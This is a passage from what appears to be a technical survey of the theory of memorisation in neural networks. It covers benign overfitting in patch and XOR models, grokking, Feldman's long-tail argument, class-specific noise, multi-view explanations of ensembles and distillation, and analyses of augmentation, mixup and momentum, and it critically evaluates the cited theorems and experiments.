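Each mislabelled example lowers γ, so a few of them could turn the neurons away from the signal if their factors gᵢ were much larger than those of the correctly labelled examples. Kou and colleagues prove that the factors stay within a constant ratio of one another. An example that the network fits less well than the others has a larger gᵢ, so its noise coefficient grows faster until the network fits it about as well. If p is small enough, the correct labels therefore determine whether γ rises or falls.

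In one experiment, Kou and colleagues trained on 20 examples in 100 dimensions, with a signal of length 5 and 10% of labels flipped. The test error fell to 10%, the lowest possible, as the training loss approached zero. Since n² is 400 here, benign overfitting can occur in far fewer dimensions than the theorem requires.

The same threshold applies to a harder task. Meng, Zou and Cao (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data*, put a + b or −(a + b) in the signal patch for one class and a − b or −(a − b) for the other, where a and b are orthogonal. No linear classifier does better than guessing on these data. Meng and colleagues prove that the ReLU network still fails to generalise well when n‖μ‖⁴ is below the order of σ⁴d.

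Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) reached a similar condition for leaky ReLU networks in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions*, without following training step by step. They prove that, for nearly orthogonal examples, every KKT point has the same decision boundary as a weighted sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label, with weights of similar size. This result covers the limit of infinite training time, which the proof of Kou and colleagues does not. It allows the share of flipped labels to be up to 0.49 times the square of the leaky slope, or about 12% for a slope of 0.5.

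### The threshold depends on how the network learns

The SNR at which memorisation becomes harmful depends on the activation function as well as the data. In *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) keep the patch model of Cao and colleagues but use a squared ReLU. They prove that ordinary gradient descent has a test error of at least 24% when n·SNR² is well below 1. The table compares the three activations for 100 examples in 10,000 dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

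| Activation | Source | SNR at the threshold | Value for n = 100, d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubed ReLU (q = 3) | Cao and colleagues | n^(−1/3) | 0.22 |
| Squared ReLU | Huang and colleagues | n^(−1/2) | 0.10 |
| ReLU | Kou and colleagues | (nd)^(−1/4) | 0.03 |

For the squared ReLU, Huang and colleagues prove failure below the value, but they don't prove that ordinary gradient descent succeeds above it. The ordering makes sense because a higher power makes large responses grow faster, and the response to noise starts out larger. If the signal's length is 5% of the noise's, a ReLU network could learn the signal while memorising, but a network with a higher power would memorise the noise before learning much of the signal.

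Changing the training algorithm can also prevent the harm. Huang and colleagues flip a small, newly chosen random share of the labels at every step. They prove that this keeps the noise coefficients below a constant while the signal coefficient continues to grow. The training loss never becomes small, but the test error is at most 2·exp(−Cd/n²) for some constant C, at signal levels where ordinary gradient descent fails. They also trained VGG-16, a deep network, on CIFAR-10 images with added high-frequency noise. Label flipping improved test accuracy, and the improvement grew with the amount of noise.

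### What counts as memorisation

In these proofs, a network has memorised an example when the example's noise coefficient has reached a constant size in some neurons, so that those neurons respond strongly to the example's noise patch. This is a property of the weights, and it doesn't imply that anyone could reconstruct the example from the network's outputs.

Memorisation can harm generalisation in two ways. With an activation of power q above 2, memorisation can fit the training set so early that the signal coefficient stops growing. With ReLU, the signal coefficient still grows, but the memorised vectors add a random response to each new input. Each memorised example contributes about 1/√d to this response, but all n together contribute about √(n/d), which harms generalisation if the signal is weak.

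### Where the proofs need nearly orthogonal noise

The split into signal and noise coefficients is unique as long as μ and the noise vectors are linearly independent, which random noise satisfies when n is less than d. The vectors don't need to be orthogonal. The factor n in the growth of γ comes from the pattern that the examples share, so it doesn't depend on the noise vectors being orthogonal either.

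Treating ρᵢ as the neuron's response to ξᵢ requires the noise vectors to be nearly orthogonal. The exact change in that response is ρᵢ plus a cross term, ρₖ(ξₖ·ξᵢ)/‖ξₖ‖², for every other example k. If the coefficients are about 1, each cross term is typically about 1/√d in size. With random signs, n of them add up to about √(n/d), or 0.1 for 100 examples in 10,000 dimensions. If they all had the same sign, they would add up to about n/√d, which is 1 for the same numbers, as large as ρᵢ itself. The coefficients depend on the data, so the proofs can't assume random signs. They allow for the worst case, which is why they require d to exceed n². Some later proofs need fewer dimensions.

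Two other steps in the ReLU proof rely on small cross terms. A neuron that is active on a noise patch with a matching label must stay active on it, as it does when the examples are orthogonal, and the factors gᵢ must stay balanced. The √(n/d) estimate of the response to new noise also assumes that the memorised vectors add up like orthogonal ones. If the noise vectors were strongly correlated, their sum and its effect on a new input could be larger.

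Signal and noise don't have to be exactly orthogonal. An accidental inner product between μ and a noise vector is typically about σ‖μ‖ in size. Kou and colleagues require ‖μ‖² to exceed σ² by a constant and a logarithmic factor, which keeps these products well below ‖μ‖².

### XOR clusters: fitting first, learning features later

In the patch model with a single pattern, a ReLU network learns the signal while it memorises the noise. Xu and colleagues proved that learning and memorisation happen at different times on the XOR clusters introduced earlier. The clusters centred at ±μ₁ have label +1, and those centred at ±μ₂ have label −1. Each input is a centre plus noise of standard deviation 1 in every coordinate, and a small share of the training labels are wrong.

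The starting weights are so small that the first gradient step almost completely determines the new ones. Each neuron becomes a multiple of the sum of yᵢxᵢ over the examples on which it started out active, about half of them. The network has roughly equal numbers of positive and negative neurons, and max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, so the kinks in their outputs cancel when the network adds them up. The output for an input x is then approximately proportional to

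(y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ)·x,

which is linear in x.

This sum contains almost none of the signal. Examples near μ₁ and −μ₁ have the same label and are about equally common, so their centres nearly cancel, and so do μ₂ and −μ₂. If x is a training example xₖ, its own term contributes yₖ‖xₖ‖², which is large enough to give the output the sign of yₖ, even if that label is wrong. A new example has no such term. If one cluster is slightly larger than its opposite, the remaining signal helps on that cluster and hurts equally on the other. The test error is therefore about 50%.

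The neurons begin to distinguish the clusters because of small imbalances at the start. Suppose a positive neuron starts out active on slightly more examples near μ₁ than near −μ₁. The first step moves it slightly towards μ₁, which activates it on nearly all the correctly labelled examples in that cluster. Near −μ₁, it stays active on only about half the examples, those whose noise it has already memorised. From then on, the pull towards μ₁ is stronger by about n/8 examples at every step, so the neuron's inner product with μ₁ grows steadily, while that of the negative neurons grows much more slowly. After enough steps, the positive neurons aligned with μ₁ dominate the output for inputs near μ₁, and the corresponding neurons dominate near the other three centres.

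Xu and colleagues prove that the network still fits every training label from a constant times n^0.01 steps up to √n steps, where their proof stops. They also prove that, over these steps, its error on correctly labelled test data is at most exp(−c·n^0.99‖μ‖⁴/d), where ‖μ‖ is the length of each centre and c is a constant. The quantity n^0.99‖μ‖⁴/d matches the one in Kou and colleagues' threshold, except that its exponent of n is slightly smaller.

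The proof uses near-orthogonality throughout. It assumes that d is at least a large constant times n²‖μ‖², which keeps the cosine between any two training inputs below a small multiple of 1/n². The experiments fall well outside this range. With 200 examples in 40,000 dimensions and centres of length about 35, n²‖μ‖² is 50 million, far more than d. The network still fitted the training set first and generalised later, and its median test accuracy reached 100%. With 2,000 examples in the same number of dimensions, median accuracy stayed near 90% even after more than ten times as many steps. This is consistent with near-orthogonality helping the network generalise despite the wrong labels in its training set.

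### How much of grokking this explains

Grokking is the onset of good generalisation long after a network has fitted its training set. Researchers named it in 2022, after seeing it in networks trained on modular arithmetic. The XOR theorem shows how gradient descent alone can produce this delay. The network quickly fits the training set with a linear classifier that relies on noise, but needs more steps to learn the features that work on new data.

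The theorem sets only a weak lower limit on the length of the delay. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) points out that it doesn't rule out generalisation beginning at the second step. The limit is a constant times n^0.01 steps, which hardly grows with the training set size n, since n^0.01 is about 1.15 for a million examples. In the experiments, a step size 10,000 times smaller spread the process over many more steps, but it also delayed the fitting of the training set.

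Xu, Vardi and Safran prove a long delay before generalisation in a simpler model, linear regression with weight decay. When the model has more weights than there are training examples, some directions in weight space have no effect on the training outputs. Fitting the training set leaves the random starting weights in those directions unchanged, and they can cause large errors on new inputs. Weight decay of strength λ multiplies these weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate, so they take on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps to fade. With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.001, that is 100,000 steps, and a small enough λ can make the delay arbitrarily long. The theorem guarantees that the training error becomes small early, while the test error stays high long afterwards but eventually becomes small too.

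*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) describes a similar sequence for a broad class of training losses. Gradient flow with weak weight decay of strength λ first fits the data almost as if there were no decay. After a time of order 1/λ, it drifts among solutions that fit equally well, towards those with smaller weights. Whether this drift improves test error depends on the problem.

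Neither weight decay nor feature learning can account for every case of grokking. The XOR network generalises late without weight decay, and the linear model does so without learning features.

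## Rare examples: when memorisation improves generalisation

In the patch model of Cao and colleagues, memorised noise never improves predictions on new data and can make them worse. But on real images, networks seem to become more accurate by memorising unusual examples, and there is a theoretical argument that they should.

### Why a rare example is worth memorising

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. A class of birds, for example, contains many species, seen close up, in foliage or against the sky. The data are long-tailed if rare subpopulations together make up a large share of the examples. A training set then contains many singletons, each the only example from its subpopulation in the set.

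Suppose a singleton is the only training example from its subpopulation, and an algorithm can't work out its label from the other n − 1 examples. Memorising the label lowers the test error by about 1/n if the subpopulation makes up about 1/n of the data, but gains almost nothing if the subpopulation is far rarer. The algorithm can't tell these cases apart from one example, so it has to memorise all the singletons to avoid missing the useful ones. This includes mislabelled singletons, as long as the given label is the most likely one. If a mislabelled example has many correctly labelled neighbours, memorising it is unnecessary and can do harm.

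Feldman proves that an algorithm's expected error exceeds the best possible by at least τ₁ for every singleton it fails to fit, where

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

and α is the frequency of a random subpopulation. This is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. In Feldman's numerical example, there are 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations, and the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. Then τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are singletons. With ten equally common classes, guessing the singletons' labels gets 90% of them wrong, which costs 0.9 × 0.17 × 0.47, or about 7 percentage points. The best possible error is about 15%.

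Feldman also defines memorisation differently from the patch-model proofs. An example's memorisation score is the probability that the trained network gives it its training label, minus the probability when that example is left out of training. In the ReLU patch model with a strong signal, a correctly labelled example has a large noise coefficient but a score near zero, because the network would have classified it correctly without training on it.

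### Measuring the benefit on images

Computing these scores directly would take millions of training runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead trained thousands of networks on random 70% subsets of each dataset. For each example, they compared the networks trained on it with those trained without it.

On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6. The highly memorised images were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled.

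The theory also predicts that many memorised examples each help with a few similar test examples. To check this, Feldman and Zhang measured how much each training image raised accuracy on each test image. On CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes, they found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, lowered overall accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Almost all the loss came from the 888 test images in the pairs, on which accuracy fell from 72% to 45%.

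Part of this benefit comes from how people collected the datasets. When the influence exceeded 40 points, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or from the same set of photographs. More than 80% of the influences were smaller, and in most of those pairs the images looked alike but came from different sets.

Most memorised images had no strong effect on any one test image. *SoK* (2023), an overview of memorisation research, makes the same point about examples from the tail in general. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 training images had memorisation scores above 0.25, but there were only 1,015 pairs in which a memorised image strongly affected a test image. A larger test set would probably reveal more pairs. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) found that the most memorised examples in language tasks also tend to be atypical.

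### What the patch model leaves out

The noise in the patch model has the same distribution in both classes, so memorising one example's noise does not help predict another example's label. All the useful information is in the signal, which every example contains, so there are no rare subpopulations to learn.

The cluster model can represent Feldman's argument more directly. If a cluster's centre is orthogonal to all the others and the training set contains only one example from that cluster, no other example helps the network learn the cluster's label. Fitting this example turns some weights towards the cluster's centre, so the network also responds to new members of the cluster. Feldman calls this link between predictions within a subpopulation "coupling", and shows that it holds for linear classifiers in high dimension if the subpopulations are sufficiently uncorrelated. The cluster theorems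 in earlier sections mostly exclude this case by assuming enough training examples to cover every cluster.

### Noise that differs between classes

Xu and Chen (2025), in *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, change the patch model so that memorised noise can improve generalisation. They keep a separate noise patch and orthogonal patterns, one pattern u_k for each class k. The noise in class k is A_kζ, where ζ has independent, symmetric coordinates of variance 1 and the matrix A_k can differ between classes. The noise has mean zero in every class and is orthogonal to all the patterns. It differs between classes only in the directions in which it varies, which its covariance describes. The network is a two-layer convolutional ReLU network with one output per class.

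Let V_kj be the average squared inner product between a noise patch from class k and an independent one from class j. (In matrix notation, this is the squared Frobenius norm of A_kᵀA_j.) If class k has n_k training examples, the noise correlation ratio is

Γ_kj = n_k·V_kk / (n_j·V_kj).

The ratio compares how strongly new noise from class k overlaps with the memorised noise of class k and with that of class j. If the two classes have the same noise and the same number of examples, the ratio is 1.

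For example, two classes might each have 100 training examples and noise with standard deviation 1 in 5,100 coordinates, only 100 of which the classes share. Then V_AA is 5,100 and V_AB is 100, so their ratio is 51.

Suppose each neuron has memorised a random half of its class, with noise coefficients of about 1. On a new class A noise patch, each example memorised by a class A neuron adds a random amount of typical size √5,100/5,100, or 0.014, to the neuron's response. Fifty of them add up to about 0.1. For a class B neuron, each example adds about √100/5,100, or 0.002, and fifty add up to about 0.014.

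Each sum is as likely to be negative as positive, but the neurons have memorised different halves of the class, so the sum is usually positive for some class A neurons. These typically respond about seven times as strongly as the class B neurons. With many neurons and approximately Gaussian sums, the noise alone gives the correct label about 86% of the time, compared with 50% if both classes had the same noise. Most errors occur when a new patch has negative inner products with most of the memorised examples in its own class.

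### What the theorem guarantees

Xu and Chen prove that the training loss becomes as small as desired. The test error on class k then depends on two ratios:

- **Strong pattern.** If n_k²‖u_k‖⁴/(n_j·V_kj) is large for every other class j, the error on class k is small. With equal classes and identical noise, this condition has the same form as the threshold of Kou and colleagues.
- **Distinctive noise.** If Γ_kj is large for every other class j, the error on the "long-tailed" examples of class k is at most the sum over j of exp(−cL²Γ_kj), where c is a constant. Long-tailed here means that the example's noise produces a response in the correct class's neurons at least of order L times the typical size.
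- **Neither.** If the pattern is weak and the noise isn't distinctive, the error on class k stays above a constant.

The second guarantee covers only examples to which the correct class's neurons respond strongly, and a strong response already makes a correct prediction more likely. These examples don't have to belong to a rare subpopulation in Feldman's sense.

Adding examples to class j lowers Γ_kj, which weakens the guarantee for class k. Xu and Chen use this to explain why discarding examples from a majority group can reduce errors on a minority group. However, the guarantee is only an upper limit on the error, so a weaker guarantee doesn't prove that the error rises.

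The theorem's conditions exclude classes whose noise doesn't overlap at all, and they limit Γ_kj to a constant when the classes are equally large. They also require the average squared length of the noise to exceed n√V_kk by constant and logarithmic factors, where n is the total number of examples. In the two-class example, the squared length is 5,100 and n√V_kk is about 14,000, so the example falls outside the theorem, although it still illustrates the mechanism.

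### The artificial data

Xu and Chen tested the predictions on five classes in 1,000 dimensions, with 100 training examples per class and 100 neurons. They set all but one of the non-zero eigenvalues of each noise matrix to 0.5 and varied the remaining one so that the noise correlation ratio ranged from 1 to 1,400. Test accuracy rose with both the length of the class pattern and the noise correlation ratio. At high ratios, accuracy was nearly optimal even when the pattern's length was close to zero.

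They also varied the number of examples per class from 10 to 200. More examples improved accuracy when the network relied on the class patterns, but made little difference when it relied on the noise. This fits the theorem, because equal class sizes cancel in Γ_kj, but differs from Feldman's theory, in which more data helps by revealing subpopulations that were missing from the training set.

These experiments are far outside the theorem's conditions, which require noise spread over many directions. If each class has its own special direction, orthogonal to the others, a ratio of 1,400 means that the noise varies more than 50 times as much along that direction as along any other. The special direction then acts much like a class pattern with a random sign and strength, similar to the centres ±μ₁ and ±μ₂ in the XOR data. A network can learn it from many examples at once, without relying on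 details specific to any one of them.

### Removing real images

For real data, Xu and Chen score each image by how much its removal would reduce the squared Frobenius norm of its class's covariance matrix. Computing this score requires no training. The highest-scoring images were visibly atypical, such as scrawled digits in MNIST and hard-to-recognise objects in CIFAR-10. Removing high-scoring images before training lowered test accuracy much more than removing the same share of low-scoring ones.

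This shows that the high-scoring images are more useful than the low-scoring ones, but many theories would predict that. Low-scoring images tend to be close to the class average, so the remaining images can easily replace them. Removing images at random would be a better control because it would show whether high-scoring images are more useful than ordinary ones. When Feldman and Zhang made that comparison on ImageNet, the difference was less than one percentage point.

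A control that removes random images still wouldn't show that memorisation caused the difference, because atypical images also add variety to the training set. It would help to check, as Feldman and Zhang did, whether the lost accuracy is concentrated on test images that resemble the removed ones.

The score itself is also a poor measure of rarity. Let z be the difference between an image and its class average, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of a class with N images. For large N, the score is approximately

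2(zᵀΣz − ‖Σ‖²)/N,

where ‖Σ‖ is the Frobenius norm. The score is therefore high when an image differs from the average in directions in which many other images in the class also vary. A detail that appears in only one image adds little to it, unless the detail is very large. Singletons, the most important examples in Feldman's argument, could therefore have low scores.

### Is class-specific noise really noise?

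Noise whose distribution depends on the class contains information about the label, so in that sense it is a feature. Xu and Chen write that networks learn "implicit features" from it. Their theorem shows that the patch model's pessimistic conclusion about memorised noise depends on every class having the same noise distribution. It doesn't show that memorisation is necessary, because a classifier could estimate each class's covariance from the whole training set without fitting every label. Feldman's argument shows that memorisation is necessary only if the other examples don't reveal the singletons' labels. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) considers it unclear how far such theoretical settings represent typical datasets.

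### Combining features seen only once

*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) uses a model closer to Feldman's idea of rarity. The model is linear regression in which every feature has its own coordinate, so the features are orthogonal. Each example contains a few features, some common and some rare. There are many more features than examples, and gradient descent started from zero finds the solution with the smallest norm.

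Suppose a training example has the target 5 and contains a common feature worth 2 and a rare feature that appears nowhere else. The other examples determine the value of the common feature, so fitting this example gives the rare feature a value of 3. If the example contained two such rare features, the minimum-norm solution would split the 3 equally between them, which would usually be wrong. Zhou and colleagues prove that this seldom happens if feature frequencies fall quickly enough. Without label noise, the model then learns nearly all the features in the training set and can predict the target for new combinations of them. With label noise of variance σ², the expected squared error on an input that combines t features that each appeared once in training is at most about σ²t.

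One experiment tested whether memorisation improves generalisation by training neural networks to add up the values of three handwritten characters. Some of the training inputs included characters from Omniglot, a collection of many alphabets, and each of these characters appeared only once. Networks that processed each image separately before combining the results could handle new inputs containing two of these characters, provided they had memorised the training data. Networks that processed all three images together did much worse, and so did networks with weight decay strong enough to prevent memorisation. Strong weight decay can also reduce accuracy in other ways, so the lack of memorisation may not be the only reason those networks did worse.

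## Several features per class: why networks miss some, and what ensembles recover

Networks can also memorise examples that contain a usable pattern for their class. Allen-Zhu and Li proposed that this happens when a class has several features and one of them is enough to fit most of the training set. They used this to explain why ensembles work. An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks, which may differ only in their random starting weights. On CIFAR-100, ten ResNet-34 networks (standard 34-layer image classifiers) had an average test accuracy of 71.66%, while their ensemble reached 76.85%.

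### The multi-view model

A photograph of a car usually shows wheels, headlights and windows, and any of these is enough to identify it. Some angles hide one or more of them. Allen-Zhu and Li call such features "views". Their simplest illustration has two classes and four orthogonal features, v₁ and v₂ for class 1 and v₃ and v₄ for class 2. In each class, 80% of the examples contain both features with weight 1, 10% contain only the first and 10% contain only the second. Every example also contains one of the other class's features with weight 0.1, as a headlight might look slightly like a cat's eye.

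The full model has k classes with two features each. All 2k features are orthogonal, though the proof extends to nearly orthogonal ones. Every input consists of k² patches. A class feature occupies only a few of them, and the rest contain Gaussian noise, which a network can use to memorise individual examples.

Any patch may also contain tiny amounts of other classes' features. With 100 classes, such a feature has a weight of at most 0.001 in each patch, but over 10,000 patches this can add up to 10, compared with about 1 for the correct feature. A linear classifier would add up these weights and fail. The network uses a smoothed ReLU, which behaves like a fourth power for small inputs and like an ordinary ReLU for large ones, so a weight of 0.001 has almost no effect.

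### How the second feature is left behind

Because of the fourth power, a neuron's response z to a feature at first grows at a rate proportional to z³, which greatly amplifies small differences in the starting weights. Suppose the strongest starting response among the class 1 neurons is 0.010 for v₁ and 0.008 for v₂. With this growth, 1/z² falls at a constant rate, which is the same for both features because each appears in 90% of the class. It starts at 10,000 for v₁ and 15,625 for v₂. When the response to v₁ reaches ordinary size, its 1/z² is almost zero, but the value for v₂ is still about 5,600, so the response to v₂ has risen only from 0.008 to 0.013.

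The network now correctly classifies every class 1 example that contains v₁, including the 80% of class 1 examples that also contain v₂. Once the network fits these well, they contribute almost nothing to the gradient. Only the 10% that contain v₂ alone could still lead the network to learn v₂, but it memorises them through their noise instead. It ends with perfect training accuracy but misclassifies new examples that contain only v₂, which are about 10% of the test data.

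In the two-class illustration, lucky guesses would bring the error somewhat below 10%. Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem assumes many classes, where guessing rarely helps. If a fraction μ of the data consists of single-feature examples, the test error is between 0.49μ and 0.51μ.

The argument also requires that the left-over examples be too few to teach the network the second feature. The main version of the theorem has k^1.2 single-feature training examples in total, or k^0.2 per class, which is about 2.5 for 100 classes. With thousands of examples per class showing only v₂, the network might well learn v₂. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the 20% used in the illustration, though that figure is useful for the arithmetic.

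### What ensembles and distillation recover

If the two features of a class are equally strong, each network learns one of them at random. An ensemble of L networks misses a given feature only if all L networks missed it, which has probability 2^−L. If 20% of examples contain only one of their class's features, the expected error is 10% for one network, 5% for two, 2.5% for three and about 0.02% for ten. This assumes that the networks that learned the feature respond to it more strongly than the ensemble responds to weak traces of other classes. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the ensemble's error is at most 0.001μ, and the number of networks it needs grows only as a power of log k.

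Distillation can transfer this gain to a single network. It trains a new network, the student, to match the output probabilities of an existing model, the teacher. These probabilities, such as 90% cat and 10% car, are called soft labels.

Suppose a class 1 example in the illustration has both of its own features and a trace of v₄. An ensemble that has learned all four features gives the two classes scores in the ratio 2 to 0.1. A student network that has learned v₃ but not v₄ gives class 2 a score of zero, so it has to start responding to v₄ to match the ensemble. The student gets this training signal even from examples it already classifies correctly, for which the ordinary labels no longer provide any. The explanation therefore depends on the weak traces. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the student's error is also at most 0.001μ.

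In self-distillation, the teacher is a single network of the same design as the student. The student learns the teacher's features as well as those it would have learned anyway. The probability that both networks miss a given feature is 1/4, so the error in the illustration falls from 10% to 5%. The theorem bounds the error by 0.26μ, under the extra assumption that the two features of each class are about equally strong.

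### The evidence from images

Allen-Zhu and Li compared these methods on CIFAR-100. They also tested linearised networks, whose training is lazy and whose features therefore stay fixed.

| Model | Single | Ensemble of ten | Ten trained jointly as one model | Distilled from the ensemble | Self-distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 71.66% | 76.85% | 68.88% | 73.74% | 73.14% |
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.38% | 81.13% | 73.18% | 79.03% | 78.12% |
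| Linearised ResNet-10 | 31.90% | 38.32% | 41.47% | 31.38% | 27.64% |

For the linearised networks, training all ten jointly worked better than averaging ten separate ones, and distillation didn't help. This suggests that ensembling helps them by providing a larger set of fixed features. For the ordinary networks, distillation recovered part of the ensemble's gain. Joint training was worse than training a single network, except for the widest networks, where it was slightly better but still worse than an ensemble. The multi-view model explains this pattern, because a jointly trained model can fit most examples with one feature per class, just as a single network does, whereas separately trained networks each have to fit the data on their own.

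The model also predicts that ensembling distilled students improves accuracy only slightly, because each student has already learned nearly all the features. Ten ResNet-34 students averaged 73.57%, and their ensemble reached 75.60%. That gain of about 2 points is much smaller than the 5 points for ordinary networks, but it isn't negligible, so the students had evidently not learned everything in the ensemble they were distilled from.

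Networks with equal accuracy can make different mistakes, and averaging their outputs reduces this kind of variance. The networks' similar test accuracies, which differed by only a few tenths of a point, are therefore not decisive evidence for Allen-Zhu and Li's claim that ensembles don't work by reducing variance. Averaging has the same effect in the multi-view model, so the model is better understood as an explanation of where the variance comes from.

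The experiments on Gaussian-like data, in which ensembles brought no improvement, have a different weakness. They compared the ensemble with the best of ten networks. Accuracy varied between networks with a standard deviation of 0.5 to 1 point, so the best of ten would typically be about 0.8 to 1.5 points above the average. An ensemble that only matches the best network therefore still beats the average one by about that much, which is less than the gain on CIFAR-100 but similar to the gains of 0.5 to 1.3 points on CIFAR-10.

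To test for multiple features more directly, Allen-Zhu and Li took the output of an intermediate layer in a trained network and trained new upper layers on only some of its channels. In one case, using an eighth of the 128 channels lowered accuracy from 78.53% to 74.93%. An ensemble of eight such networks, each using a different eighth, reached 81.74%, almost the same as the 81.84% for an ensemble of eight networks that used every channel. The channels contain overlapping information about the class, as the model requires. However, the eight networks together used all the channels, so the ensemble's accuracy doesn't show that networks trained on the same input learn different features.

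### Repeating self-distillation

If a student adds its own features to its teacher's, it should be able to teach a second student, which would learn still more. In the illustration, the error would fall from 10% to 5%, then 2.5%, then 1.25%. Pham, Cho and colleagues tested this in *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) with three rounds on CIFAR-10, using two network designs and three weightings of the true labels against the teacher's outputs.

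The first round of self-distillation usually helped, but later rounds didn't steadily improve accuracy. In one setting, accuracy went from 95.57% to 95.80%, then to 95.58% and 95.62%. Allen-Zhu and Li had also noticed that repeated self-distillation adds very little. The model predicts that each gain will be half the previous one, so after a first gain of 0.23 points, the second would be about 0.12, roughly the size of the random variation between runs. The lack of steady improvement alone is therefore not strong evidence against the model. But without strong data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), the second round lowered accuracy in all six settings, and with augmentation it raised accuracy in three of the six. The simple picture of accumulating features doesn't explain why a student would so often do worse than its teacher.

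Pham and colleagues also found that students did better when taught by larger ensembles, as the multi-view model predicts, but never matched the ensembles themselves. An ensemble of independently trained networks outperformed one made of a teacher and its successive students. The model can explain this, since students inherit their teacher's features and so make more similar mistakes.

Their own explanation is that self-distillation leads to flatter minima, where small changes to the weights raise the training loss less. In most of their measurements, the first student was at a flatter minimum than its teacher. But flatness doesn't track accuracy reliably in their results:

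- On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the first student was more accurate than its teacher (95.94% against 95.23%) but at a sharper minimum.
- On CIFAR-10, augmentation made the teacher more accurate and its minimum sharper.
- A training method that explicitly seeks flat minima gave higher accuracy than self-distillation without augmentation, although the distilled students were at flatter minima.

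Pham and colleagues discuss a third explanation, from earlier work by Mobahi and colleagues on kernel regression. In that setting, each round of self-distillation restricts the solution to fewer basis functions. This could improve accuracy at first and reduce it later, which fits the results of repeated rounds better than accumulating features does. However, the theory assumes squared error, and the image classifiers used a different loss. One round can help under all three explanations, so an improvement after one round can't distinguish between them.

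### Augmentation, mixup and momentum

Researchers have adapted the model to explain several other training techniques. In Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022), in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, each example contains just one of K orthogonal features, and some features are rare. Most cows in a dataset might face right, for instance. Suppose the features have length 1, the noise has length σ, and the activation is a power q for small inputs. The threshold of Cao and colleagues then applies to each feature separately. The network learns a feature present in a share ρ of the n examples before it memorises those examples only if

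nρ > σ^q,

ignoring constants. If σ is 5 and q is 3, a feature has to appear in about 125 examples. With 1,000 examples, the network learns a feature that appears in half of them but memorises the examples of one that appears in 5%.

Flipping each image horizontally gives the network as many left-facing cows as right-facing ones. Shen and colleagues model augmentation as transformations that turn every feature into every other, so each feature appears in n of the nK augmented examples. Here n is 1,000, well above 125. They prove that the network then learns all the features, whereas without augmentation it misclassifies about half the test examples with rare features. The results apply at the moment the network first fits the training set, and they don't rule out that it learns the rare features later.

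Flipping an image of a brown cow can't make the cow black. *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning* (Zou, Cao and colleagues, 2023) studies such cases with mixup, which trains on weighted averages of pairs of examples and their labels. Mixing a common feature v with a rare feature v′ of the same class produces patches of the form λv + (1 − λ)v′. As the network responds more strongly to v, its update along the whole patch grows, including along v′. In the paper's model, standard training misclassifies nearly half the examples with rare features, while mixup reaches a test error close to zero at some point in training.

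Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Learning Diverse Features in Multi-View Data with Midpoint Mixup*, stay closer to the original model. They always mix two examples in equal parts, and every example contains both features of its class in varying proportions. Suppose a classifier responds only to the first feature of each class, with a score of 10 at full strength. An example with 90% of that feature scores 9, and an example of another class with 10% of its first feature scores 1. Their midpoint then gets scores of 4.5 and 0.5, but the mixed label requires equal scores. The scores are equal for every pair only if the classifier responds equally to both features of each class. They prove that this kind of mixup learns both features, whereas standard training learns only one for almost every class. Either network would classify ordinary test data perfectly, because every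 example contains both features, so the benefit appears only if a feature is missing at test time.

Momentum updates the weights using a running average of past gradients. *Towards understanding how momentum improves generalization in deep learning* (Jelassi and Li, 2022) explains its benefit with a single feature that is strong in most examples and weak in a few. Once plain gradient descent has fitted the strong examples, little gradient remains, and the network memorises the weak ones. With momentum, the earlier gradients keep strengthening the feature until the network can also use it on the weak examples. To test this, Jelassi and Li shuffled the colour channels in 10% of CIFAR-10 images. Momentum raised accuracy from 68.3% to 79.5% overall, and from 34.8% to 53.3% on the altered images.

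### Could the model fail a test?

In all these explanations, the network first learns whatever fits most examples, the gradient shrinks, and the network memorises the remaining examples unless some technique prevents it. The datasets differ, however. In the account of ensembles, most examples contain both features; in the account of augmentation, each contains one; and in the account of momentum, all share a single feature. When theorists design a dataset around a technique, a proof that the technique helps shows that the mechanism is possible, but not that it operates in real images.

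Some predictions could have failed. If mixup works by helping the network learn rare features early in training, turning it off partway through should not hurt test accuracy. Zou and colleagues found that accuracy was similar or better when they did this. They also found that mixup still worked on CIFAR-10 when they mixed the labels in different proportions from the images, which counts against the common explanation that mixup works by making the network behave linearly between examples.

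Shen and colleagues tested whether extra correct examples can be useless or even harmful if they all contain the common feature. They added such examples to a balanced training set of artificial data. Unless the noise was very large, accuracy on balanced test data stayed the same or fell.

Jelassi and Li found that momentum did not help on Gaussian data, which have no shared feature of varying strength. It also helped much less on CIFAR-10 with data augmentation and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. That would make sense if these techniques recover the same information as momentum.

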